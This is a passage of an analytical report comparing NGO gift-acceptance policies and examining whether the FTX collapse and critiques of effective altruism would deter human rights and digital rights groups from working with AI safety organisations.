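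The person or group with the final say over a donation differs between organisations. At EFF, the executive director decides case by case. Under Human Rights Watch's *Policies and Guidelines on Donations* (2012), its business and human rights director reviews every gift the organisation has asked for, and unsolicited gifts above $25,000. Under ACLU of Ohio's *Gift Acceptance Policy* (2016), only the board can approve an exception. Two NGOs with identical rules could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same donor.

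Disclosure rules make it difficult to take a controversial donor's money quietly. The *Fundraising Policy* of EDRi, a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, allows it to accept support only from donors it can name publicly. The *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) of Data & Society, an American research institute, rules out anonymous donations and promises to list gifts above $10,000. EFF gives more weight to its donors' privacy. It keeps as little information about them as it can and does not screen them invasively, partly because opponents have tried to obtain its donor records to intimidate people.

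### Eight policies compared

AlgorithmWatch invites companies to give on its *Corporate Donations* page, but reserves the right to refuse or refund money that could interfere with its research or that comes from a company whose aims contradict its values. The table compares these rules with those of the other seven organisations.

| Organisation | Refuses outright | Checks or limits | Bars a technology billionaire's foundation? | Rule on co-signing or coalitions |
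|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | Governments and officials; companies it works on, their direct competitors, and the owners and leaders of either | All solicited gifts; unsolicited gifts above $25,000 | No, unless the billionaire owns or helps to run such a company | None |
| Amnesty International | Money linked to human rights violations; government money, except for human rights education | Companies at any amount; foundations above €10,000 a year | No, but it screens the foundation | Only where money is involved |
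| ACLU | Government money | None listed nationally; the Ohio affiliate refuses gifts that could damage its reputation | No | None |
| EFF | No category of donor | Case by case | No | None |
| Public Citizen | Government and corporate money | None listed | No | None listed |
| Access Now | United States government money | Four conditions that apply to every donor | No | None, but it refuses money that would jeopardise relations with partners |
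| EDRi | Support it cannot disclose | Companies may supply at most 30% of the budget, and normally 7.5% of the previous year's income each | No | None |
| AlgorithmWatch | Companies whose aims contradict its values | Any gift that could interfere with its research | No | None |

Some of these documents are old. Human Rights Watch's corporate rules date from 2012, and *Human Rights Watch (HRW)*, a profile by the hostile critic NGO Monitor, refers to a newer fundraising policy from December 2020. Amnesty's guidelines date from 2018. EDRi's limits are current, because its *Funding* page repeats them beside its 2025 donor list. Under those limits, an organisation with an income of €2 million could take up to €600,000 from companies in total and up to €150,000 from any one company.

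Human Rights Watch's rule on corporate money comes closest to barring donations from technology fortunes. The organisation refuses money from any company that its current work focuses on, and from that company's direct competitors. It treats a company's owner, directors, officers and holders of at least 10% of the shares as part of the company. The rule could therefore exclude a gift from the founder of a social media company, even if it came from the founder's personal money.

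The rule would affect the main AI safety donors differently. Musk still controls several companies, so Human Rights Watch would have to refuse his money if it was working on any of them or on a direct competitor. While he worked for the Trump administration in 2025, its ban on money from senior officials might also have applied. Moskovitz left Facebook's management long ago, and his Facebook shares would be a problem only if they amounted to a tenth of the company. Buterin's gift to FLI came from his own cryptocurrency, and FLI is a nonprofit, so the corporate rule would not normally apply to an FLI grant. The ban on competitors matters more for people who run AI companies or own large stakes in them.

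Human Rights Watch can refuse any gift that might undermine its credibility, independence or reputation, and most of the other seven organisations have similar wording in their policies. According to its *Vision, Mission & Values*, AlgorithmWatch takes only funding that leaves it free to address issues thoroughly and objectively. A director could cite a clause like this to turn down a grant from Coefficient Giving, or interpret it as allowing the grant. When one of these organisations refuses an AI safety donor, its policy will usually have permitted the refusal but not required it.

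### Letters, coalitions and free help

The European template does not cover joint letters, because it defines funding as voluntary support for which the NGO gives nothing in return. An NGO's communications staff might still advise against signing one, but they would be relying on their judgement of how it would look.

It is less clear how these rules apply to a coalition, because its members often receive help that nobody calls a grant. The template counts services and office space as funding, and Amnesty includes free consultancy and conference facilities among the gifts it can screen. If an AI safety group paid for the coalition's lawyer or flew members to Brussels, a cautious compliance officer might want to review that support. Amnesty also screens joint funding applications with partner organisations, so a campaign that began with a shared letter could fall under its gift policy once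 the partners applied for money together.

Access Now refuses funding that jeopardises its relationships with partners and the communities it supports. Amnesty asks its branches to bear in mind how their fundraising decisions affect like-minded NGOs. An organisation with no objection to Moskovitz might therefore decline his money because its closest allies dislike effective altruism. A few hostile groups could deter several others, and this would not show in the others' written policies.

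However, Access Now's clause concerns money, and the organisation puts no similar condition on coalitions. It looks for other civil society organisations to apply for funding with.

### Whose money they have taken

The grant record goes against the prediction that NGOs would refuse money from the same donors for work on other issues. Open Philanthropy recommended a $45,000 grant to the ACLU Foundation to support a fellowship for Zoe Brennan-Krohn, a disability rights lawyer who planned to work on moving people with mental disabilities out of jails and into communities. The grant came through its criminal justice programme, which also supported Color of Change.

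In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave $200,000 to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which works with more than 200 civil rights groups, for advocacy on federal criminal justice reform. The money paid for staff time and overheads. Open Philanthropy noted the Leadership Conference's strong position on risk assessment, which scores people, often by algorithm, on how likely they are to reoffend or miss a court date. The grant's subject was therefore close to the present harms that established NGOs now raise about AI. Leadership Conference staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's announcement before publication and evidently did not mind the public association.

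Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to EFF is even more relevant because it was partly for AI governance. Two of the eight organisations in the table, EFF and the ACLU, have accepted money that Open Philanthropy recommended. Neither the ACLU nor the Leadership Conference had a standing objection to the donor that would also explain a refusal to work on AI.

All of these grants came before FTX failed. Afterwards, in August 2023, Open Philanthropy reportedly gave €294,400 to the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of green groups, and it also funded Cordaid, a Dutch aid organisation. Neither is mainly a human rights or digital rights group, so the grants are weak evidence about NGOs that campaign on AI, but they do suggest that some NGOs still found Open Philanthropy acceptable as a funder.

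Human Rights Watch has taken much larger sums from another technology fortune. The Schmidt Family Foundation, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy set up in 2006, gave it $4,325,000 in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch. Grantable's *Human Rights Watch Inc*, a profile compiled from American tax filings, lists $6,665,000 from the foundation in 2024. The foundation was the largest of 172 recorded grantmakers, providing about a fifth of the $34.3 million in grants listed for 2024 and 2025. Its share of Human Rights Watch's total income would be smaller, because the profile leaves out direct gifts from individuals and may lack recent filings.

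InfluenceWatch's *Schmidt Family Foundation* page also identifies Amy Rao as both the foundation's vice president and a co-chair of Human Rights Watch. The European template offers NGOs several ways to handle a funder on the board. The mildest requires the funder's representative to withdraw from decisions about the grant, and the strictest bars such representatives from the board. Human Rights Watch may well have safeguards of its own. But its biggest recorded grantmaker is the Schmidts' foundation, so it has no general rule against taking money from technology billionaires. Schmidt is not one of effective altruism's main donors, though, so his grants cannot show how Human Rights Watch would respond to one from Coefficient Giving.

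EDRi's funders in 2025 included the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and Luminate, which is funded from Omidyar's eBay fortune. It also took money from companies such as Mozilla, NordVPN and Vodafone Germany. AlgorithmWatch depends even more heavily on grants, which made up €1.93 million of its €2.01 million income in 2025, or about 96% (AlgorithmWatch, 2026). Donations brought in only €35,379. An organisation with this funding could not survive if it refused all foundation money.

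### The European survey

*Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) is the closest thing to a survey of what money such organisations accept. In February 2023 the European AI & Society Fund asked its grantees about their other income. They named 41 philanthropic funders, and two thirds of the grantees received money from at least one of the foundations behind the fund. Most also sought individual donations, membership fees or public money, and several did paid consultancy. Only one reported accepting corporate donations.

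The survey is weak evidence that European NGOs object to corporate money. Taking part was voluntary, grantees described their own finances, and the fund set no format for the answers, which makes them hard to compare. The fund was supporting 30 organisations at the time but did not report how many replied. A grantee without corporate donors may never have been offered a corporate donation. EDRi and AlgorithmWatch both have rules for accepting company gifts, which suggests that the single positive answer understates how many organisations were willing to take them. The survey does not report money from effective altruists separately.

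The fund criticized new technology philanthropy for giving founders more control and having fewer governance mechanisms than traditional foundations. Its June 2023 review cited FLI as an example and described it as largely funded by Musk's foundation, although Buterin had made a far larger gift two years earlier. NGO staff who relied on the review would have screened Musk instead of Buterin. The mistake shows that a partner's reputation can depend on a donor who no longer provides much of its funding.

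### Crypto gifts

Several well-known nonprofits stopped taking crypto donations in 2021 and 2022, which could raise the question of whether they must also avoid the groups that Buterin and Bankman-Fried funded. Greenpeace stopped in May 2021 because of bitcoin's energy use. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, paused crypto donations in January 2022 after complaints about their climate impact. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, stopped in May 2022 after a vote by its volunteers, some of whom also worried that accepting crypto looked like an endorsement.

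All three acted before FTX failed, and energy use was a main concern in each case. They objected to a kind of asset, whoever gave it. FLI would normally pay a grant by ordinary bank transfer, so an NGO that refuses bitcoin on environmental grounds could accept FLI's dollars without breaking its rule, even though the dollars came from Buterin's crypto.

EFF still accepts cryptocurrency and has published unusually detailed rules for it. It became cautious about bitcoin in 2011 and gave some back, then began accepting it again in 2013. Its policy, updated in May 2022, is to sell donated coins and shares, generally within three business days of the first reasonable chance on a public exchange. This leaves EFF with no financial interest in whether a coin or company does well. Selling donated AI company shares the same way would remove one conflict of interest, but the NGO would still have received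 the money from somebody with a stake in the industry.

### Refusals on record

In 2004 the ACLU turned down $1.15 million from the Ford and Rockefeller foundations, although it regarded both as friends and allies. Its executive director explained the decision in *ACLU Declines Ford and Rockefeller Grants Due to Restrictive Funding Agreement*. After the attacks of September 2001, the foundations had added vague conditions about terrorism and bigotry to their grant agreements, and the ACLU feared that these could restrict lawful speech. Even a reputable AI safety donor could be refused if it tried to control what a grantee said about AI.

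In 2012, Human Rights Watch accepted money from Mohamed Bin Issa Al Jaber, a Saudi businessman, after investigating complaints from workers at his company. The Intercept's *Human Rights Watch Took Money From Saudi Businessman* (2020) identified the company as Jadawel, where some managers were six months behind with wages. According to NGO Monitor, Human Rights Watch received $470,000 and promised not to use it for LGBT advocacy in the Middle East and North Africa.

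In February 2020 Human Rights Watch (2020) returned the whole donation, apologized, and announced an independent investigation into why its vetting had failed. It also banned gifts with restrictions that exclude particular social groups. An AI safety group therefore can't assume that an NGO with a written policy will refuse a donation that breaks it. Human Rights Watch's staff also have good reason to be more careful with the next rich donor, whatever the donor's views on AI.

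None of the eight organisations' published funding policies mentions turning down a donor linked to effective altruism. This is unsurprising, since EFF keeps rejected offers confidential and Amnesty International decides for itself how much to tell outsiders about a refusal. NGOs also have to consider how disclosure could affect future grant applications. The European AI & Society Fund had to promise confidentiality before its survey because grantees feared losing grants if they talked openly about their fundraising.

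## The FTX collapse and how far the damage spread

The crypto exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had used customers' money to cover risky bets by his trading firm, Alameda Research, as The Paypers' *FTX obtains court approval for its bankruptcy plan* explains. Police in the Bahamas arrested him that December. A New York jury convicted him of fraud a year after the collapse, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

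Bankman-Fried often told journalists that he had gone into finance only because of "earning to give", effective altruism's advice to take a highly paid job and donate much of the income. He was still a student when MacAskill gave him that advice in 2012, according to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a philosopher's critique. In 2022 MacAskill was advising the FTX Future Fund. Text messages from a lawsuit later showed that he had also tried to interest Musk in buying Twitter together with Bankman-Fried.

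*Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) described how the movement's leading figures reacted. MacAskill said that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the principles of effective altruism. Moskovitz, by then the movement's largest remaining donor, was more critical of the movement, writing that it had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him a convenient way to rationalise it, and that both were bad. An NGO that connected the fraud with the movement was therefore making a connection that the main funder of AI safety had already made in public.

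### The Future Fund's AI grants

The Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its update on the EA Forum. AI accounted for 76 of these grants and investments and about $20 million, or 15% of the money. The fund spent more on the effective altruism movement itself ($34 million) and on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million). By September the total had reached $160 million.

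Most of the AI grants the fund described went to researchers and students. Ought, a small research organisation, received $5 million to build a research assistant on top of a language model. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million to work on the theory of alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. More than twenty university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, mainly on AI safety. The Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 and best known for its work on nuclear weapons, was an unusual recipient. Sempere's *FTX grants* lists $1 million for it to employ two people for three years on AI policy and skilled immigration.

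The fund relied heavily on personal networks. It gave more than a hundred people their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved their proposals within 72 hours. It funded 69 of the more than 1,700 applications to its open call. The fund had hoped to attract founders from outside its usual circles, but most of the applications that interested it came from effective altruists or people already working on its priorities. Human rights organisations were unlikely to have received any of this money for AI work, so few had any to give back when the fund closed.

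The fund closed abruptly. Its leaders resigned on the day of the bankruptcy, saying they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that funded the grants and that they would probably be unable to honour many of the fund's promises.

### Claims on the grants

A charity that had spent its Future Fund grant honestly could still have to repay it. American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company recover some of the payments it made in the two years before it filed, and all of the fund's grants dated from 2022, within that period. Good faith protects a charity much less than a supplier, because a supplier can show that it delivered goods worth what it was paid, while a charity usually gave the donor nothing in return.

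The biggest known settlement within the movement involved Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, Giving What We Can and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. The charities announced in *EV updates* that they had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They assured other donors that they would not use their gifts for the settlement without the donors' knowledge and support.

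Effective Ventures had also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed a very large number of internal messages and files, and found nothing to suggest that staff, project leaders or trustees had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the full findings, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. It conceded that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern, tightened its checks on donors and decided to turn its projects into independent organisations. The repayment might reassure an NGO that worries about association with the movement, but the NGO would have only Effective Ventures' summary to help it judge what the leaders knew or should have asked.

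The Center for AI Safety had a more public dispute. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to it in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). That is almost six times what the Center received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* reported that the payments ran from May to September and that the Center had rejected a request from FTX's new management. On 25 October 2023, the management asked a Delaware court for a subpoena ordering the Center to hand over records of the payments and any contracts. Such a request is not an accusation of wrongdoing, but it put the Center's name in headlines next to Bankman-Fried's during his trial, five months after its statement on extinction had made it one of the best-known AI safety groups.

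FTX had put far more into AI as an investor than as a donor. It bought $500 million of shares in Anthropic in 2021, and its stake stood at about 7.8% when a judge approved its sale in early 2024, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. FTX told the court that the shares had risen significantly in value, so Bankman-Fried's creditors benefited from the AI boom.

Litigation has kept the scandal in the news. In September 2023, Fortune (2023) covered a lawsuit by FTX against Bankman-Fried's parents, partly over $5.5 million in gifts to Stanford University, where his father taught. The parents' lawyers called the claims completely false. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026) reported that a law firm, an auditor and a former basketball player had agreed to pay people who lost money through the exchange.

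### Recipients outside the movement

Bankman-Fried also gave to news organisations, mostly through Building a Stronger Future, a foundation he ran with his brother. These organisations had no stake in defending effective altruism, so their response is a useful guide to what an established NGO might have done.

The investigative newsroom ProPublica had accepted a three-year, $5 million grant for reporting on pandemics and biosecurity. It suspended the grant on the day of the bankruptcy and decided in December 2022 to return the $1.6 million it had already received, but nobody yet knew who was entitled to the money. ProPublica did not reach an agreement with the FTX estate until November 2023, according to an update to its announcement of the gift (ProPublica, 2022).

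Others took longer to decide or had more to lose. Anchorage Daily News' *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO* (2022) reported that Vox Media had spent $14,000 of a $200,000 grant and intended to return the rest once a restitution fund existed. The Intercept had received $500,000 of a promised $4 million and was still considering what to do. It told readers in a fundraising email that losing the rest had left "a significant hole in our budget". Semafor, a news start-up, had taken Bankman-Fried's money as an investment. Nieman Lab's *Semafor has raised $19 million, replacing money from Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that the new funding was partly to replace the roughly $10 million that would go to his creditors. The new backers included a network founded by Charles Koch, a famously partisan donor.

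Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, avoided the difficulty. It applied to the Future Fund, which offered $7.5 million, but Our World in Data's trustees turned the money down after due diligence and other checks. Its director did not tell Kahn what the checks had found.

ProPublica's leaders said they were returning the grant because of the alleged fraud, and they said nothing against effective altruism. PYMNTS's *Nonprofit Newsroom ProPublica to Return Grant From Bankman-Fried Foundation* also noted that several recipients had themselves approached FTX's new managers to offer money back. These organisations were giving up money that might belong to defrauded customers, which is a much narrower reaction than avoiding everyone the same donor had funded.

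An article in Nonprofit Quarterly describes three ways a nonprofit can respond when a donor it has honoured is disgraced. It can return the gift and remove the donor's name, keep the gift but remove the name, or keep both. An NGO that has only signed a letter with one of the donor's grantees has no gift to return or name to remove. About all it can do is withdraw its signature or decline to sign the next letter, though declining leaves no record.

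### How disgrace could reach an NGO

Suppose a consumer organisation was considering a joint letter with the Center for AI Safety in late 2023. For the FTX collapse to stop the letter, the Center first had to have a link to Bankman-Fried, which the $6.5 million provided. Someone then had to publicise that link where the consumer organisation's supporters would see it. Those supporters had to blame the organisation for working with the Center, although the organisation itself had received nothing from FTX. Finally, its director had to decide that their disapproval would do more harm than the letter would do good.

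A director can also take that last step without waiting for the others. Staff who expect a bad headline may avoid a partner even if none of their supporters have heard of it. In PR Daily's *How nonprofits can win back the public's trust after repeated scandals*, marketing professor Vijay Viswanathan used "reputational cascade" for the point at which even people who benefit from an organisation no longer want to be associated with it.

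The most relevant experiments on disgraced donors are in *When tainted money should fund public goods*, for which Rahwan and Leuker (2023) asked 2,019 members of the American public whether an institution should accept a hypothetical donation. Only 18% favoured accepting money that a convicted donor had made through investment fraud, but 52% favoured accepting it when the donor had committed the same kind of crime and the money came from elsewhere.

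Rahwan and Leuker put similar cases to a further 2,566 members of the public and to 694 professional fundraisers. The fundraisers were stricter, with 37% willing to accept money of unclear origin from a convicted fraudster, compared with 52% of the public. They were also warier of large gifts, accepting 67% of $100 gifts from questionable donors but 50% of $100,000 gifts. They accepted 25% of $100,000 gifts from convicted criminals.

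Both groups were much more willing to accept money from controversial donors who had no criminal conviction. Eighty per cent of fundraisers and 84% of the public would accept money from the head of a company that some people admired and others accused of bad practices. When the accusation was about data privacy, more than 85% of each group would accept the money. Moskovitz, whose fortune began with Facebook, is much closer to that case than to Bankman-Fried's. If established NGOs think like these fundraisers, most would be troubled by FTX money but few by Coefficient Giving's.

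The fundraisers also linked a gift's acceptability to trust more closely than the public did. The correlation between how acceptable they found a gift and how they expected it to affect trust was 0.72, compared with 0.32 and 0.52 in the two samples of the public. NGO staff may therefore worry more about losing trust than their own members' views justify. In a separate survey of 52 fundraisers, 18 had a policy on controversial donors, and only four of those policies banned gifts from criminals.

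In these experiments everyone knew about the crime before deciding, whereas the Future Fund's grantees took the money when Bankman-Fried was still admired. The experiments also cover only the institution that receives the gift, not the organizations that partner with it. The closest evidence on partners is about charities that did something wrong themselves.

*Charity Misconduct on Public Health Issues Impairs Willingness to Offer Help* (Yin, Mao and Ke, 2021) reports an experiment in which 440 Chinese adults, most of them students, read an invented news story about a charity that had either used pandemic donations properly or misused them. They then rated their willingness to give on a scale that ran to 100. Average willingness to give to the charity in the story was 72.3 if it had used the donations properly and 5.6 if it had misused them, a difference of about 67 points. Misuse also lowered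 willingness to give to any other charity of the reader's choice, but only by about 6 points (69.6 compared with 75.7), less than a tenth as much.

An NGO that publicly partners with a tainted group would presumably suffer more than the readers' favourite charities, which had no connection with the culprit. It might also gain by keeping its distance, because in another of the experiments, people became more willing to give to an honest charity when they read about it just after a dishonest one.

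### What the public knew and thought

Few Americans knew enough about effective altruism to have a negative opinion of it. In 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 people and reported that 22% were familiar with the movement. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) argues that this was almost certainly wrong. In an earlier survey of 6,130 people, 19% said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 2.6% appeared to have heard of it after the strictest checks. In October 2023, eleven months after the collapse, the figures were 16% and about 1%. The pollsters found no dramatic rise in awareness at any point between May 2022 and October 2023.

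Surveys of public awareness need checks because people claim to recognise terms that sound plausible. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and included an invented term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which 8% said they had heard of. For effective altruism, the figure was 12%, but the estimate fell to between 1% and 2% when respondents had to explain the term. FTX was better known, at 16%, down three percentage points from the year before. Only 4% had heard of Open Philanthropy.

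In the 2025 survey, 65% to 70% of the few people who knew the movement viewed it positively, and 20% to 28% viewed it negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX rated it lower, at 4.4 on average against 5.6 for those who hadn't. The gap is consistent with reputational damage, but it comes from perhaps a hundred people, and those who follow financial scandals may differ from the others in many ways.

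If an NGO had 10,000 American members who resembled the general public, between 100 and 200 of them would know what effective altruism is, and between 20 and 56 would dislike it. NGO members are probably better educated than average, and awareness rises with education. But even if awareness were five times as high, fewer than 300 members would know the movement and dislike it, and some of those would have disliked it before FTX.

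The movement's own members took the collapse much harder. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 round-up of surveys, includes a December 2022 poll of effective altruists in which over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leadership. Of 951 people who rated their satisfaction with the community before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower score afterwards and 4% a higher one. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports that satisfaction then fell slightly further, from 6.99 out of 10 at the end of 2022 to 6.77 a year later. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023) examines data on donations, giving pledges and newsletter subscriptions as well as attitudes, and reports a clear and sizeable deterioration across several measures.

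Students hardly noticed the collapse by comparison. Of 233 who had heard of effective altruism, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what the term meant or where they had first heard it. These questions could miss some of the damage, since a student could think less of the movement because of FTX without mentioning it in either answer.

None of these surveys sampled the staff of established NGOs or the foundation officers who fund them. Their opinions matter most here, and they are more likely than the NGOs' members to have read about Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. The June 2023 round-up mentions reports that people who work in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. One of its compilers suspected that effective altruists in policy jobs were overestimating how much outsiders cared, but nobody seems to have checked this by asking outsiders.

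### Critics and NGOs after November 2022

Writers who already disliked effective altruism used the scandal to criticize it. In late 2022 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, published an essay in Wired titled *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*. She argued that the movement's influence on AI research had helped create a race to build harmful systems. Bankman-Fried's downfall made the essay timely, but her complaint was about the work donors had funded and did not depend on FTX's collapse.

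John Naughton, writing in the Guardian, also used the collapse to criticise the movement. In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, the philosophers Táíwò and Stein warned that without a change of course the movement would end up as "a lab and playground for wealthy donors". Newspapers returned to the subject when Bankman-Fried went on trial. In the Observer column *Ineffective altruism*, Malik (2023) found the idea of getting rich to give money away morally shaky. Molly White noted in *Effective obfuscation*, published in her newsletter Citation Needed, that many people outside Silicon Valley first heard of effective altruism as Bankman-Fried rose and fell. These people had no earlier, better opinion of the movement for the collapse to damage.

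Gebru later wrote a longer paper with the philosopher Émile Torres on the links between effective altruism, longtermism and older movements that hoped to transform humanity through technology. In *What is TESCREALism?*, Morris credits Torres with shaping his understanding of Bankman-Fried's philosophy. By then FTX had become one example in a broader case against the ideas behind AI safety, and an NGO could accept or reject that case without having an opinion on the fraud.

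No established NGO appears to have said publicly that it left a coalition, withdrew a signature or refused a joint campaign with an AI safety group because of FTX. The objections NGOs published were mostly about other things. AlgorithmWatch objected to longtermist ideas, and the European AI & Society Fund, writing seven months after the collapse, objected to the control that technology philanthropy gives founders. A few NGOs outside the AI field accepted money from Open Philanthropy in 2023.

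So far, the evidence is slightly against the prediction that NGOs would pull back after November 2022. They had little to pull back from, because the Future Fund, like most AI safety donors, had paid for research and training, and there were hardly any joint campaigns for an embarrassed NGO to leave. These sources would also miss quiet refusals, such as a director ignoring an invitation in 2023.

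Comparing the amount of joint work before and after the collapse would not isolate its effect either, because OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Over the following months, many organisations that had never worked on AI had to decide what they thought of it, and AI safety groups had far more reason to approach them.

Comparing two AI safety groups over the same months partly avoids this problem, because ChatGPT raised interest in both. The Center for AI Safety received at least $6.5 million from FTX. FLI took in almost no new donations in 2022, so it cannot have received a large FTX grant that year. If NGOs were reacting to Bankman-Fried's money, they should have been more reluctant to work with the Center than with FLI. If they were equally reluctant, they either did not distinguish between groups they associated with effective altruism or had reasons unrelated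 to FTX. The comparison is imperfect because FLI was linked to Musk, which could also have put NGOs off.

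## The objection that donors set the agenda

An NGO can object to AI safety donors even if none of them has done anything disgraceful. The objection is that a few very rich people have decided which dangers from AI deserve attention, and that the groups they fund are crowding out organisations that represent people AI is already harming. An NGO that believes this has a reason not to sign even a joint letter, because its signature would make the donors' priorities look widely shared.

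### Speaking for civil society

The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) made this argument about three months after FLI's pause letter. The fund complained that FLI "presents itself as a civil society organisation" and attends many of the same European policy forums as the fund's grantees, although Musk's foundation largely funded FLI. It added that the views of most signatories were already well represented in policy, through industry or as influential academics. It argued that many policymakers would take FLI's well-publicised position as the view of civil society, in place of the positions of groups that work on fundamental rights, social justice and affected communities.

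Suppose an official in Brussels has four seats for civil society at a meeting on a draft AI law. The official gives one to FLI, whose letter was widely reported, and a disability organisation misses out, although nobody decided to exclude it. If a digital rights group had signed the letter, the official would have had even more reason to think FLI spoke for such groups. The argument therefore applies to every step of partnership.

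The fund was wrong about Musk. FLI's accounts show that Buterin's gift in 2021 was worth about 160 times as much as the Musk Foundation's. But the mistake is understandable. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the foundation gave FLI €3,531,696 that year and was its largest listed donor, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* also called it a major donor.

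Much of the complaint still holds after the correction, because FLI depended on one rich donor even more heavily than the fund realised and had no members to answer to. However, Buterin attached no conditions to his gift, so it is hard to argue that he tells FLI what to campaign for. A better argument is that his gift let FLI's leaders promote views they already held, on a scale that few groups working on present harms could match.

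The fund has a stake in this dispute because it raises money for organisations that compete with FLI for policymakers' attention. That is a reason to check its facts, but its worry about who gets the seat would be reasonable no matter who raised it.

### AlgorithmWatch's three criticisms

AlgorithmWatch has published a fuller case against the ideas behind much AI safety work. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp (latest notes dated August 2025), makes three philosophical criticisms.

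The criticism begins with technological determinism, the assumption that AI will inevitably progress to superintelligence. Once people accept this, they stop asking what kinds of AI a society wants and who should build them, and ask only how to align superintelligence. The criticism fits some AI safety thinkers better than others. FLI asked laboratories to stop in its letter, and PauseAI wants a halt to development. These demands would make little sense if superintelligence were inevitable.

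The next criticism is false precision. Longtermists multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would affect, and the number of future people is so large that it overwhelms everything else. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future and a research programme would reduce the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand. Its expected benefit is:

0.0001 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 100,000,000 lives.

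A law that saved a million people alive today would look a hundred times less valuable than the programme. Even if the programme's supporters had overstated its effect a hundredfold, it would still be as valuable as the law. Nobody can check whether they have overstated it. Müller and Spielkamp point out that the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from expert opinion about something that has never happened, unlike the probability of heads, which comes from repeated coin tosses.

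They also suspect that these calculations favour dangers with short, simple chains of causes. For example, human rights violations could erode democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. They consider this as plausible a route to collapse as a misaligned AI, but it is harder to model and gets far less attention from longtermists. They concede that only empirical research could show how common this bias is.

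Finally, they argue that campaigning against human extinction is less politically neutral than it seems. Almost everyone shares the goal, but the method behind the campaign gives less weight to moral views that are hard to express in numbers. Many human rights advocates, for example, believe that benefits to other people cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, and a method that adds up harms and benefits cannot accommodate such a rule.

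Müller and Spielkamp also write that longtermism and effective altruism "receive outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions, its ideology and its political allies, especially the Trump administration. They cite Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending and its funding of an aide to an American senator. Their point about the administration is now less convincing, since Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, has attacked the same donors and groups.

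They also suggest why companies might welcome talk of extinction. The risk costs investors nothing today, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it does not. This argument is more convincing about research grants than about campaigns, since a six-month halt to training would have cost the leading laboratories a great deal.

AlgorithmWatch is not dismissing the future. Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, and they accept longtermism's basic moral claim that future people matter. Yet they conclude that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while longtermist methods dominate. They give four reasons:

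- Longtermists multiply expected value across endless future generations.
- Their cost-benefit analysis cannot recognise principles such as human rights.
- Their formal treatment of uncertainty hides how speculative it is.
- The people who control the long-term narrative also command significant resources.

Changing donors would address only the last of these objections. An AI safety group could answer most of the others without changing donors, by arguing from dangers to people alive today and accepting that rights can limit what a calculation justifies.

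### The reply to the pause letter

FLI's letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Three days after the letter appeared, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected it in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic, and had proposed them in their own paper. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations.

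They complained mainly that the letter ignored harm that was already happening, as companies exploited workers and took data on a huge scale, synthetic media spread, and power became concentrated in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology and described FLI as a longtermist organisation.

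They agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions, but they did not want academics caught up in the excitement about AI to make them either. They wanted a say for migrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills.

The statement does not mention FLI's donors, and Musk appears only as a signatory and one of the world's richest men. Its authors do blame the race to build larger systems on the profit motive, and they describe many academics as financially beholden to Silicon Valley. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI". She could have meant its donors or simply people who share its views.

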